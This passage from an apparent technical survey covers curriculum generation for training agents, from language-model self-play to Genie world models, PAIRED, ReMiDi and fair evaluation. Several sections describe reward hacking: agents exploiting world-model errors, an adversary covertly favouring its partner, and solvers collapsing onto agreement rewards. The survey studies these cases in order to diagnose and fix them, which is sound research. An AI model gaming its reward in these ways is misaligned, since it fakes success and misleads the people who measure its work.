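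The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and it peaks at s = 0.5. Two successes in eight attempts give a reward of 0.5, compared with 0.75 in Absolute Zero. The proposer also gets a small reward for each subtask and for using a variety of actions.

Liu and colleagues tested three versions on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments, also in text) and AppWorld (simulated apps). The success rates come from the benchmarks' own tests.

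| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer writes the task without exploring | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Proposer explores first | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
| Proposer explores and marks subtasks | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

Without exploration, self-play on ScienceWorld left the model no better than before training, when it scored 7.0 percent. Subtasks added 14 to 19 points, mostly on complicated tasks in AppWorld. The subtasks change both the problems the proposer writes and the rewards the solver receives, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

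Human-written tasks were still better for training. Agents trained on them reached 62.7 percent on AppWorld, 49.6 percent on ScienceWorld and 95.7 percent on ALFWorld's unseen test set, where Explorer-Zero reached 85.1 percent. But when Liu and colleagues trained agents with self-play first and then on human-written tasks, scores rose to 69.2 percent on AppWorld and 63.3 percent on ScienceWorld. These agents also had 200 extra training steps, so part of the gain may come from longer training.

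## Generating the world itself with a learned model: Genie

OMNI-EPIC and DiCode write levels as code, but a physics or game engine still runs them, so a level can contain only what the engine supports. A *world model* replaces the engine with a neural network that predicts what an agent will see after each action. Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known attempt to build one that can produce almost any kind of world on request.

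### Predicting one frame at a time

A conventional simulator stores the state of the world, such as the position and speed of every object. It applies its rules to calculate the next state and then draws a picture of it. A Genie model keeps a history of frames and actions instead. If an agent in a corridor turns left, the model uses the earlier frames and the action to predict a frame that shows the left-hand wall, then adds that frame to the history. The agent sees the new frame and acts again.

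Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, describe the probability of an imagined episode by multiplying three factors at every step:

π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a) × R(r | s, a)

Here π is the policy, and T and R give the probabilities of the next situation s′ and the reward r after action a in situation s. A Genie model supplies only T, so the reward must come from another source. The agent trains on the model's learned version of T, which may differ from how the real world behaves.

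### Finding the actions in unlabelled video

To learn how actions change the picture, a network needs examples of actions and the changes that follow. The internet has plenty of gameplay video, but almost none of it records which buttons the player pressed. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Genie*, the paper on the first model, by having a network infer the actions from about 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform game video.

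Genie's *latent action model* has two parts. The encoder takes the earlier frames and the next one, and outputs one of eight codes. The decoder takes only the earlier frames and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame. Eight codes are far too few to describe a picture, so the code is useful only if it carries what the decoder can't predict from the earlier frames, which is mostly what the player did. For example, if a character stands at a ledge and is in the air one frame later, the encoder might output code 3. If that code helps to reconstruct jumps in thousands of other videos, it comes to mean "jump".

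After training, a person or an agent picks the codes, and a second network predicts the next frame from the chosen code and the earlier frames. The codes have no names, so a new player has to try each one to find out what it does.

Bruce and colleagues also used the encoder to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a platform game. They trained a policy to imitate the codes and needed only about 200 examples with real button presses to translate the codes into the game's controls. This policy scored as well as one trained on the expert's true actions. The experiment shows that the codes correspond to real actions, but the agent learned from recordings, not inside a generated world. The first Genie would have been poorly suited to training agents because it produced about one frame per second at 160 by 90 pixels and kept only 16 frames in memory.

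### Genie 2, Genie 3 and Genie 4

The later models generate three-dimensional worlds and accept ordinary controls. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single image and responds to a keyboard and mouse. It compresses each frame into a smaller set of numbers, and a large network predicts the next set from the earlier ones and the player's action. The full model was too slow for real-time play, which required a faster version with lower image quality. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that *Genie 3* allows real-time interaction at 24 frames per second.

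| | Genie 2 (December 2024) | Genie 3 (August 2025) | Genie 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Up to a minute, but 10 to 20 seconds in most published examples | A few minutes | About a minute |
| Resolution | 360p | 720p | Not stated |
| Memory | Can redraw places that return to view | Reaches back up to a minute | Objects and visual details can drift |
| Control | An image to start, then keyboard and mouse | A text description, navigation controls, and typed events such as a change of weather | Text or an image to start, then camera controls and typed instructions at any time |

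The figure for Genie 2's resolution comes from Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. A 720p frame has four times as many pixels as a 360p frame.

Memory is difficult because the model generates each frame from its own earlier output, so small errors can build up. A minute at 24 frames per second is 1,440 frames. If a player walks past a tree and returns a minute later, the model has to recover the tree from frames generated that long ago, and it has to do this many times per second as new commands arrive. Genie 3's consistency emerged from training, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, and nobody programmed the model to keep a map of the world.

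Sources disagree about how long Genie 4's worlds last. Google DeepMind's page on the model, *Genie 4*, gives about a minute of continuous interaction. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. That doesn't match the "few minutes" Google DeepMind gave for Genie 3, though the comparison may refer to that model's one-minute visual memory. The company's figure is safer, and it means Genie 4 supports shorter sessions than Genie 3.

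Genie 4 improves mainly on realism and control. It generates sound, people move more naturally, and collisions and flowing water are more convincing. Google's video generator, Gemini Omni, keeps the images realistic, and a Gemini language model breaks complicated requests into steps. Google DeepMind warns that drift becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complex edits, and when the player moves around a scene. It offers the model to developers and to some paying subscribers, who use it through Project Genie, a tool for creating and exploring generated worlds.

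The computer scientist Jeff Clune suggested in 2019 that endless learning might need a space broad enough to include any kind of environment, and that a neural network acting as a universal simulator could provide it. The SIMA Team (2025) writes in *SIMA 2*, a paper on an agent that plays video games, that Genie has achieved this. That claim is premature because a world that lasts a minute can't contain a task that takes an hour, and Google DeepMind lists interaction among several independent agents as unsolved for both Genie 3 and Genie 4. An autocurriculum like hide and seek depends on such interaction.

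### What agents have done in Genie worlds

Each announcement has presented Genie as a way to train agents. Parker-Holder and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Genie 2 could give future agents a limitless curriculum. Two years later, Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 still lists agents learning new skills in its worlds as a future application.

The early demonstrations tested agents without training them. Parker-Holder and colleagues used an image of two cabins to start a Genie 2 world, then told SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in video games, to open the blue door or the red one. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested a later version of SIMA in a set of Genie 3 worlds, with several goals in each. These tests show that an agent can act in a generated world long enough to do something simple.

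SIMA 2 also learned in generated worlds. It is a small Gemini model that the SIMA Team trained further on recordings of people playing games, and then with reinforcement learning. It receives video and outputs key presses and mouse movements. Without this training, Gemini models succeeded on only 3 to 7 percent of the game tasks. The team first placed SIMA 2 in realistic Genie 3 scenes, which looked nothing like its training games, and found that it could often walk to a place it was told to find.

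The team then used one copy of Gemini to set tasks that look achievable from the current situation and another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, so it needs no new human demonstrations.

The team tried this first in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. The agent initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. In a second experiment, Gemini chose the tasks and concentrated on skills where the agent was weak, such as using the crafting menu. With people giving it instructions as it played, the trained agent then built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do.

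Using worlds generated by Genie 3, the SIMA Team trained an agent in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural ones, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. This is the most direct evidence that skills learned in Genie worlds can transfer to a different kind of generated scene, though the SIMA Team calls it a preliminary example. The tasks were mostly navigation. The team also chose the training worlds itself, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program can build a curriculum out of Genie worlds.

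Speed is another obstacle. AdA, the XLand agent, trained for 100 billion steps. At one step per frame, a single Genie 3 world running at 24 frames per second would take about 130 years to produce that many. Thousands of copies could run at once, but each needs enough hardware to generate video in real time. SIMA 2 avoided this problem by starting with an agent that already knew how to play games.

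The robot work with Genie 4 is at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind has shown its largest language model, Gemini 4 Argon, writing a detailed plan for a robot's task and passing the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs. In *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, Deutscher (2026) gives the example of an arm soldering two car parts, for which Argon could turn a short request into dozens of detailed prompts. Engineers could use the resulting footage to train robots by example. But the arm in such footage solders the parts because the caption describes it doing so, and this doesn't establish that any particular motor commands would produce that movement. The demonstration shows that Genie 4 can illustrate a plan, but training a robot policy on the result and transferring that policy to a physical machine are still forecasts.

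### A complete curriculum inside a learned model

Güzel and colleagues built a much smaller world model than Genie, but they ran the whole loop inside it, from generating levels to testing the trained agent. They used seven games from Procgen, with its usual 200 training levels. Their agent never played the real games during training and had to learn from recordings, a setting called *offline* reinforcement learning.

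1. **Record.** For each game, Güzel and colleagues collected a million steps of play on the 200 training levels. Some came from expert agents, some from half-trained agents that scored about half as well, and some from agents that moved at random. The mixture shows the model both good play and a wide range of mistakes.
2. **Train the world model.** A diffusion network learns to predict the next frame, 64 by 64 pixels, from the last four frames and actions. It starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in five steps. A second network learns from the same recordings to predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. Both are then frozen.
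3. **Generate.** The program takes a frame from the recordings as a starting point and picks a length between 5 and 22 steps. The agent acts, the world model predicts what happens, and the agent learns from the predicted rewards.
4. **Score and replay.** Half the time, the program tries a new random starting frame and length. Otherwise it replays a stored pair, favouring those with the highest positive value loss, one of the regret estimates used in robust replay.

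A "level" here is a starting frame and an episode length. Unlike a random seed in Procgen, it doesn't reproduce the same episode when replayed, because both the agent's actions and the world model's random noise can change. The program therefore selects situations worth practising from.

The table gives average scores on unseen levels of the real games, with three training runs per method. The first column of scores shows the best of six methods that learn directly from the recordings. In five of the seven games, the best method was simple imitation of the recorded play.

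| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random starts and lengths | World model with the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

The curriculum scored 17 to 47 percent higher than the best method without a world model. (The paper gives a gain of 35 percent for Maze, but the scores work out at 25 percent.) With random starts and lengths (middle column), the world model did about as well as learning directly from the recordings, and slightly worse in two games. Adding the curriculum to the same world model raised scores by 16 to 41 percent, so almost all of the advantage came from choosing what to practise. This benefit was much clearer than the one replay brought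 in Craftax.

The program's choices also changed during training. In CoinRun, it at first replayed episodes of about the same length as random selection would. After about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, it began to select considerably longer episodes more often. The agent scored lower on these, although the program had been given no information that longer episodes were harder.

Each agent trained at roughly 14 steps per second and took about four days on one graphics card. The curriculum is also confined to situations near the recordings, since every episode starts from a recorded frame and lasts no more than 22 steps. Güzel and colleagues suggest that larger world models such as Genie could remove this limit. Their method would need a reward to train agents in those models, and in Procgen it could learn one only because the recordings included the score.

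### Where the reward comes from

The walker's reward formula uses the distance moved, which the simulator tracks. A Genie world consists only of pictures, so no variable records how far the agent has walked or whether a door is open. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 has no information about the goal and only simulates the results of the agent's actions.

Güzel and colleagues predicted the reward from recordings, which works for a game that keeps score but not for ordinary video of a street or a kitchen, because there is no score to learn from. The SIMA Team had a similar problem with commercial video games, whose internal state is rarely accessible. It often detected success with a program that read on-screen messages, such as a notice that the player has collected an item. That is hard to do in Genie worlds, where legible text often appears only if the prompt includes it.

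This leaves a judge that watches the video, like the Gemini model that scored SIMA 2. It can score any task that someone can describe in words, which no hand-written formula can do. The SIMA Team adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. But in the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained the agent on the judge's scores and reported its gains in the same kind of score. An agent that had only learned to look successful on video would also show gains. The results in ASKA are more convincing because building a shelter is an event in the game itself.

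Deutscher quotes Genie 4's developers as saying that Gemini reviews the incoming frames to "verify that each step succeeded". Gemini uses this check to adjust its plan for the scene, whereas a judge for training would have to record the agent's failures without changing the world. If the same component steers events towards the requested outcome and measures whether that outcome occurred, the agent may get credit for something it didn't cause.

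### Learning from the model's mistakes

Agents can exploit flaws in a learned model, just as the hide-and-seek agents exploited flaws in a hand-written physics engine. A learned model can be wrong about situations that were rare in its training data, and an agent may reach them because it behaves differently from the players in the recordings.

In an invented example, reaching a coin in a game earns 10 points. The safe route works 60 percent of the time, so it averages 6 points. A shortcut past a spinning saw works 10 percent of the time, so it averages 1. Few recorded players touched the saw, and the world model wrongly predicts that the character survives it 90 percent of the time. In the model, the shortcut therefore averages 9 points. The better an agent learns in the model, the more reliably it takes the shortcut, which usually fails in the real game.

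Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent inside a learned model of a Doom level where monsters throw fireballs, and scored it by how many time steps it survived. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing. With the least random version of the model, it averaged 2,086 there and 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of an agent that moved at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. The agent's score in the model fell to 918, but its score in the real game rose to 1,092.

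Güzel and colleagues limit the problem in other ways. Short episodes that start from real frames give errors little time to build up, and varying the episode length keeps the agent from exploiting a fixed ending. The agent also trains on the average prediction from several copies of the reward predictor's final layer. If four copies predict 0 and one predicts 10, the agent still expects 2 points, so it has some reason to go where the predictions disagree. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement would be more cautious. Güzel and colleagues tested their agents in the real games, where any tricks that worked only in the model would have lowered the scores in the table. The agents still improved, so such tricks didn't cancel out the benefit of practice.

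The curriculum could make exploitation worse, though, because a regret estimate can't distinguish an error in the world model from a skill the agent has nearly mastered. When the model makes an error in the agent's favour, the episode goes better than expected, which raises its positive value loss. The program would send the agent back to the faulty situation until it had learned to expect the false reward. The score would then drop, but the agent would still exploit the error.

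Larger models make different mistakes. Parker-Holder and colleagues published some of Genie 2's, including a ghost that appears in a garden while the player does nothing. This is harmless in a demonstration, but it matters in training if the agent can trigger such events and the judge rewards them. Drift creates a similar risk. If an agent has to fetch a key and the key vanishes when the agent looks away, the agent fails through no fault of its own. If a key appears whenever the agent looks away and back, the agent may learn to do that instead of searching.

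## Recognizing and fixing a generator that stalls, degenerates or cheats

A learner can exploit flaws in a physics engine or a learned world model, but the generator can also spoil training by running out of new problems, repeating itself, or earning its reward without giving the learner anything useful to practise. The learner's training score is a poor way to detect these generator failures, because it rises when the problems get easier.

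### When the supply of new problems dries up

When the count of newly solved problems flattens, as it did in the original POET, the problem space may be exhausted, or problems may only be taking longer to solve. When the count slowed in Enhanced POET, Wang and colleagues could tell that problems were taking longer to solve, because new courses still passed the admission filter regularly.

Logging the share of candidates that pass the filter separately from the training time per solved problem helps show whether a generator has stalled. If only the training time rises, the curriculum is getting harder, as it should. If the share falls towards zero, more training won't help, and the usual remedy is an encoding that can describe more kinds of problem. A badly set filter also makes the share fall, as in the maze where POET's score limits rejected almost every new level.

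### An adversary that stops varying its levels

PAIRED's adversary can keep earning reward while its levels get worse. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, found two signs of this in the logs.

One sign of a failing generator is a sharp drop in the *entropy* of the adversary's policy, which measures how unpredictable its choices are. An adversary that places a wall on any of the 169 squares of a 13-by-13 board with equal probability has an entropy of ln 169, about 5.1. If it always picks the same square, the entropy is 0. When the entropy collapsed in one set of mazes, the adversary used fewer and fewer walls, and its agents did badly on unseen mazes.

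The other sign appeared in the car-racing game. The protagonist's score levelled off while the antagonist kept doing well, and after about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that were easy for the antagonist, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Because this gap remained, the adversary could keep earning its reward from trivial tracks.

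Mediratta and colleagues attribute these problems to the fact that the adversary's task is hard to learn. The adversary gets only one reward per maze, and the same maze may earn a different reward later because the two agents it trains alongside keep changing.

They tested two main remedies. The first is an *entropy bonus*, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the training objective. With a coefficient of 0.05, choosing a square uniformly at random adds about 0.26, and always choosing the same square adds nothing. The second trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, much as Bob learned from Alice's demonstrations. The table gives the average success rate on 12 unseen mazes after training with 25 blocks, with five runs per method.

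| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with an entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust replay | 64% |

Imitation did not help without the bonus. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the bonus worked best without imitation. In car racing, the best version combined the bonus with imitation in both directions, and it beat robust replay. The bonus is the first thing to try, but whether to add imitation depends on the environment.

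The bonus doesn't fully fix the lack of variety, which Mead and colleagues still saw in generators that build the whole maze in advance. They think it explains much of those generators' poor performance. Their own generator builds the maze as the agent explores, and its levels vary more because the agent's partly random movements affect what the generator builds. They added more variety by starting the agent in a random place.

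### An adversary that favours its partner

A rising regret estimate can be a sign of cheating. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a robot experiment in which PAIRED failed. The adversary could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which is the regret estimate that the adversary and the antagonist are both trained to maximize.

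The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary told the agents apart. The agents may have begun to visit different states, so the adversary could tell from the current state which agent was playing. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognize.

This would look like successful training in the logs unless someone compared the forces on the two agents. PAIRED's mazes avoid this problem because the adversary finishes the maze before either agent moves, so both face the same walls. Making the adversary commit to its forces in advance should prevent the problem here too.

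A designer can also estimate regret without an antagonist. In *SPADE* (2026), a language model writes environments as code, with a short hint for each one. Its reward is the estimated regret, which is the agent's average score with the hint minus the same agent's average score without it. In one environment the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, so the reward was 0.35. An environment that the agent always solves, or can't solve even with the hint, gives the designer almost no reward. But the designer could still get a high reward by writing an environment that asks for an arbitrary password and a hint that contains it, even though practice would not close the gap between the two scores.

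### Regret that practice can't reduce

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a T-shaped maze. The agent has to turn left or right at a junction without seeing which side the goal is on. The correct turn scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. An agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is lowest when it turns each way half the time, which gives an average score of 0 and a regret of 1 wherever the goal is.

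The generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores at most 0.9 and failure scores 0, so regret never exceeds 0.9. A generator that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes after the agent has nothing left to learn from them. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

In one experiment, robust replay used an exact measure of regret, yet the replayed levels became almost entirely T-mazes and the agent did badly on unseen ordinary mazes. A poor regret estimate therefore couldn't be the cause. The warning signs are a replay store filled with one kind of level and regret that stays high despite practice. A learnability score wouldn't catch the problem, because it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and success in a T-maze is a coin flip. A measure of learning progress would catch it.

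Their remedy, ReMiDi, works in rounds:

1. The agent trains on high-regret levels for a fixed number of steps.
2. The program starts a new store and looks for high-regret levels again. It rejects a level if everything the agent sees and does there could also have happened on a level from an earlier store.
3. The agent trains on the new store, but the program updates its policy only at points that the agent can distinguish from the earlier levels. This roughly preserves what it learned before.
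4. The program repeats the last two steps a few times.

Beukman and colleagues prove that if each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its worst-case guarantee and the highest regret among the remaining levels never rises.

In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, scoring 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent could see the answer on some levels but not on others, where the rewards were ten times as large. Guessing on a level with a hidden answer scores 10 × (1 − 63)/64 on average, or about −9.7, while the best possible score is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. On a level with a visible answer, the regret can't exceed 2. Robust replay trained almost entirely on levels with hidden answers and produced an agent that couldn't use a visible one. ReMiDi's agent solved all the levels with visible answers and guessed as well as robust replay's agent on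 the others.

ReMiDi also did better than robust replay with four simulated robots. The generator could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required an arbitrary action the robot had no way of knowing. ReMiDi's average walking scores ranged from 193 to 344, and robust replay's from −50 to 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, which they concede has rarely been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the usual regret estimates are imprecise, so the problem may grow as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires checking whether the same sequence of observations could occur on an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their small worlds, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

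### Levels that differ only on paper

Two mazes with different walls can give the agent the same experience, for example if they differ only in a corner it never visits. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore argue against measuring novelty by a level's settings, which is how the original POET measured it. Enhanced POET's rankings avoid this problem but need a population of agents.

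CENIE measures a level's novelty from the experience of a single agent. It records the agent's recent situations and the actions it took in them, then fits a set of overlapping bell curves to the record to estimate the density p(x), which is how common each combination x of situation and action is. A level's novelty is the average of −log p(x) over an episode. If the density is 0.5 throughout, the novelty is 0.69, and if it is 0.01, the novelty is 4.6. CENIE drops old entries from the record, so situations the agent hasn't met for a long time count as new again. It chooses which levels to replay by a weighted mixture of novelty and regret.

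Teoh and colleagues measured how much of the space of situations and actions each walker had covered by the end of training. CENIE raised coverage from 43.4 to 55.3 percent for robust replay and from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for ACCEL. They flattened the data onto a two-dimensional map and counted the occupied cells, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing methods.

Wider coverage came with better results. On 51-by-51 mazes, adding CENIE raised robust replay's success rate from under 10 percent to nearly 50 percent, about the same as ACCEL's. Adding CENIE to ACCEL made little difference on those mazes but helped on five of the six walker courses. In walker training, ordinary ACCEL mostly replayed easy and moderate courses, while the version with CENIE gradually added challenging ones. Teoh and colleagues suggest that regret stagnation kept ACCEL on the easier courses. They don't show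 that the regret on those courses was irreducible, though, so CENIE may have helped just by adding variety.

In *G-Zero* (2026), the proposer writes a question and a hint, and earns a reward when the hint changes the solver's answer. A long, wordy hint could change the answer without being useful, so the system penalizes length. Language models also repeat themselves, so the system groups questions with similar wording and gives each question a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 64, a question with 15 near-copies gets a penalty of 16/64 = 0.25, and a unique question gets about 0.016.

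*R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in penalties of this type. If the penalty covers only the current batch, the proposer can repeat questions that did well in earlier rounds. A penalty that compares wording also misses questions that need the same skill. For example, a question about two taps filling a tank and one about two people painting a fence share few words but are solved the same way. A good penalty therefore needs a record of earlier questions and a way to compare the reasoning that questions require.

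The reward itself can also cause copying, as the gradient-based reward did in *CompassPlay*'s theorem-proving experiment. With the ordinary difficulty reward, the proposer saw the same kind of source statement, but the share of near copies fell below 1 percent by round 40.

### Survive or Collapse: training with and without a filter

Most of these remedies change the reward or the way levels are ranked. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that in language-model self-play, the admission filter decides whether training survives. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver on a task like Absolute Zero's deduction problems, in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. The filter admits a program only if it runs without error and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any response in the right format enters training.

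They also varied the rewards. The solver was rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreement among its 16 answers. Suppose the true output is 12, and ten of the answers are 14 and six are 12. Under the agreement reward, each wrong answer earns 10/16 = 0.625 and each right one earns 0.375. The proposer earned more when the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer itself had stated.

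Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language to rule out explanations specific to Python. The language has 15 operators, and every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The table shows the accuracy of all seven configurations. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the invented language.

| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Invented language |
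|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the solver learned in every configuration with the filter, and training collapsed in every one without it. The agreement reward failed because the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to 1 and the accuracy close to 0. Grading on true outputs failed because the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on details such as the random order of a set, so the solver learned little even from correct answers.

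In the invented language, that second failure can't happen. Solvers graded on true outputs didn't collapse without the filter, although they didn't clearly improve. Each run's score comes from 150 test problems and has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.50 and 0.58 are both consistent with no change. The collapse under the agreement reward recurred, which is good evidence that Python's quirks didn't cause it.

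Pu and colleagues also report a "grounded proposer paradox". Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when its proposer used true outputs as the answer key. They suggest that this proposer writes cleaner problems, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly. The evidence for this is thin, since it rests on the speed of collapse in one pair of configurations, and in the invented language the same proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The explanation also seems to conflict with their claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems.

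### How much a filter can leak

Filters are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, from 0 to 100 percent. Both roles trained without true answers. At a leak rate of 5 percent, accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20 percent, but only 0.004 at 40 percent.

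The gap is therefore the number to log, because it gives warning long before the test score drops. An average over several tests can hide the collapse. At a leak rate of 40 percent, the average over a mixed set of tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, although the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

For a fixed set of problems, theory predicts that training should break down only when the check no longer separates good problems from bad ones, which here means a leak rate of 100 percent. According to Pu and colleagues, self-play is more fragile because bad problems also change what the proposer writes next.

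### A proposer with nothing left to offer

Even with a perfect filter, learning stalled after about 440 steps. Accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems, then more slowly as the solver practised on stored ones. Late in training, only 0.7 percent of proposals still qualified for the training pool, or about one of the 128 made at each step.

Pu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since few of the proposals still suited the solver's level, although it looks like POET running out of courses. Loosening the filter to leak rates of up to 20 percent didn't change the share of usable proposals. The researchers also trained one model with a strict filter for 150 steps and then switched to a 5 percent leak. At step 500 its accuracy was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for the strict run. But a run that leaked 5 percent from the start did almost as well as the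 strict one, so chance variation between runs may be large. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding outside problems or designing the curriculum better, but they didn't test either.

### Filtering compared with reward design

Pu and colleagues conclude that what enters training matters more than how the system scores it. Their results strongly support this for avoiding collapse in Python. XLand gives weaker support from a different setting. Its agents did much worse without the tests for choosing tasks, but they still learned.

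The result doesn't show that reward design is unimportant, because work on better rewards generally keeps a filter in place. *CompassPlay* keeps Absolute Zero's checks on programs, so its gains of less than three points add to the benefit of those checks. The gains are small compared with the difference between 0.67 and 0.007, but a builder who already has a strict filter can't get that larger benefit again. Pu and colleagues also say their filter could be combined with the Guide, the model that scores relevance in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*.

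Better rewards can also take a lot of compute. The most direct method trains a copy of the solver on each group of new problems and measures how much it improves. *CompassPlay* tested a version of this method, called SOAR, and found that 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. *CompassPlay*'s own method took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps and ended with higher accuracy.

A filter like the one in *Survive or Collapse* checks only that a problem has a stable answer. Both versions of the T-maze would pass, since the goal in each stays in the same place, and so would a thousand copies of the same easy program.

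## Testing whether the generated curriculum helped

A generator's problems can pass every check and still produce a worse agent than random easy levels would. To find out whether the curriculum helped, a researcher has to train agents in several ways and compare them on problems that none of the methods influenced.

### Setting up a fair comparison

The first step in a test is to set the compute budget and choose the unit for measuring it. In their benchmark on four-legged robots, Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulated steps, with 300 million for one robot and a billion for each of the others. On the Go1 robot, ACCEL learned from 786 million of its billion steps and used the rest to score candidate levels. The budget didn't count the steps taken by PAIRED's second agent, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the other methods and took almost twice as long.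 Rutherford and colleagues matched running time in some of their experiments by giving their own method fewer training updates. Researchers should report both steps and running time, because a method that looks efficient in steps can still be slow to run.

The budget should also include human effort. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), on AI systems that make things such as charts, argues that giving two systems the same number of model calls doesn't make the comparison fair if one gets richer feedback or more expert review.

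Researchers should choose the test problems before training, because problems chosen afterward can easily favor one system. In POET's comparisons, for example, every target was a course that POET had already solved. Random levels make a less arbitrary test than hand-designed ones, but they can't show how an agent copes with a different kind of problem. On three of the five robots, the method that did best on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain such as stairs and trenches.

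A generated curriculum needs to be compared with training on random easy levels, random levels of mixed difficulty, and a simple handwritten curriculum. If it beats only training on levels drawn from the full range of difficulty, the gain may come just from practising on easier levels.

Training runs also vary by chance, so each method needs several. On the W01-TEK robot, one variant of PAIRED solved 70.3 percent of random levels on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points. Training on random easy levels gave 90.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the best method reached 91.2. Gilewicz and colleagues treat a method as tied with the best if a statistical test can't distinguish them, so a tie means only that five runs were too few to show a difference. The PAIRED variant tied with the best method because its results varied so much, while the easy levels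 did not tie despite their higher average.

### Reporting the worst cases

An average can hide levels that an agent always fails. In this invented example, two agents attempt 20 solvable levels. For each agent, the hardest 10 percent are the two levels on which it does worst.

| | Success on 18 levels | Success on the 2 hardest | Average over all 20 | Average over the hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
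| Agent A | 90% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Agent B | 80% | 60% | 78% | 60% |

Agent A has the higher overall average, but Agent B is the safer choice if the robot can't avoid difficult ground. Rutherford and colleagues call the average over the hardest levels the *conditional value at risk*. This measure works only if the levels are solvable, because both agents would score 0 on the two hardest levels if those were impossible.

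A program can check whether a maze is solvable by searching for a route. Rough terrain has no such test. For part of their analysis, Gilewicz and colleagues therefore counted a level as solvable if any trained robot of the same type, from any method, had succeeded at least once. The resulting list depends on which methods were included, and it leaves out levels that a better method might have solved.

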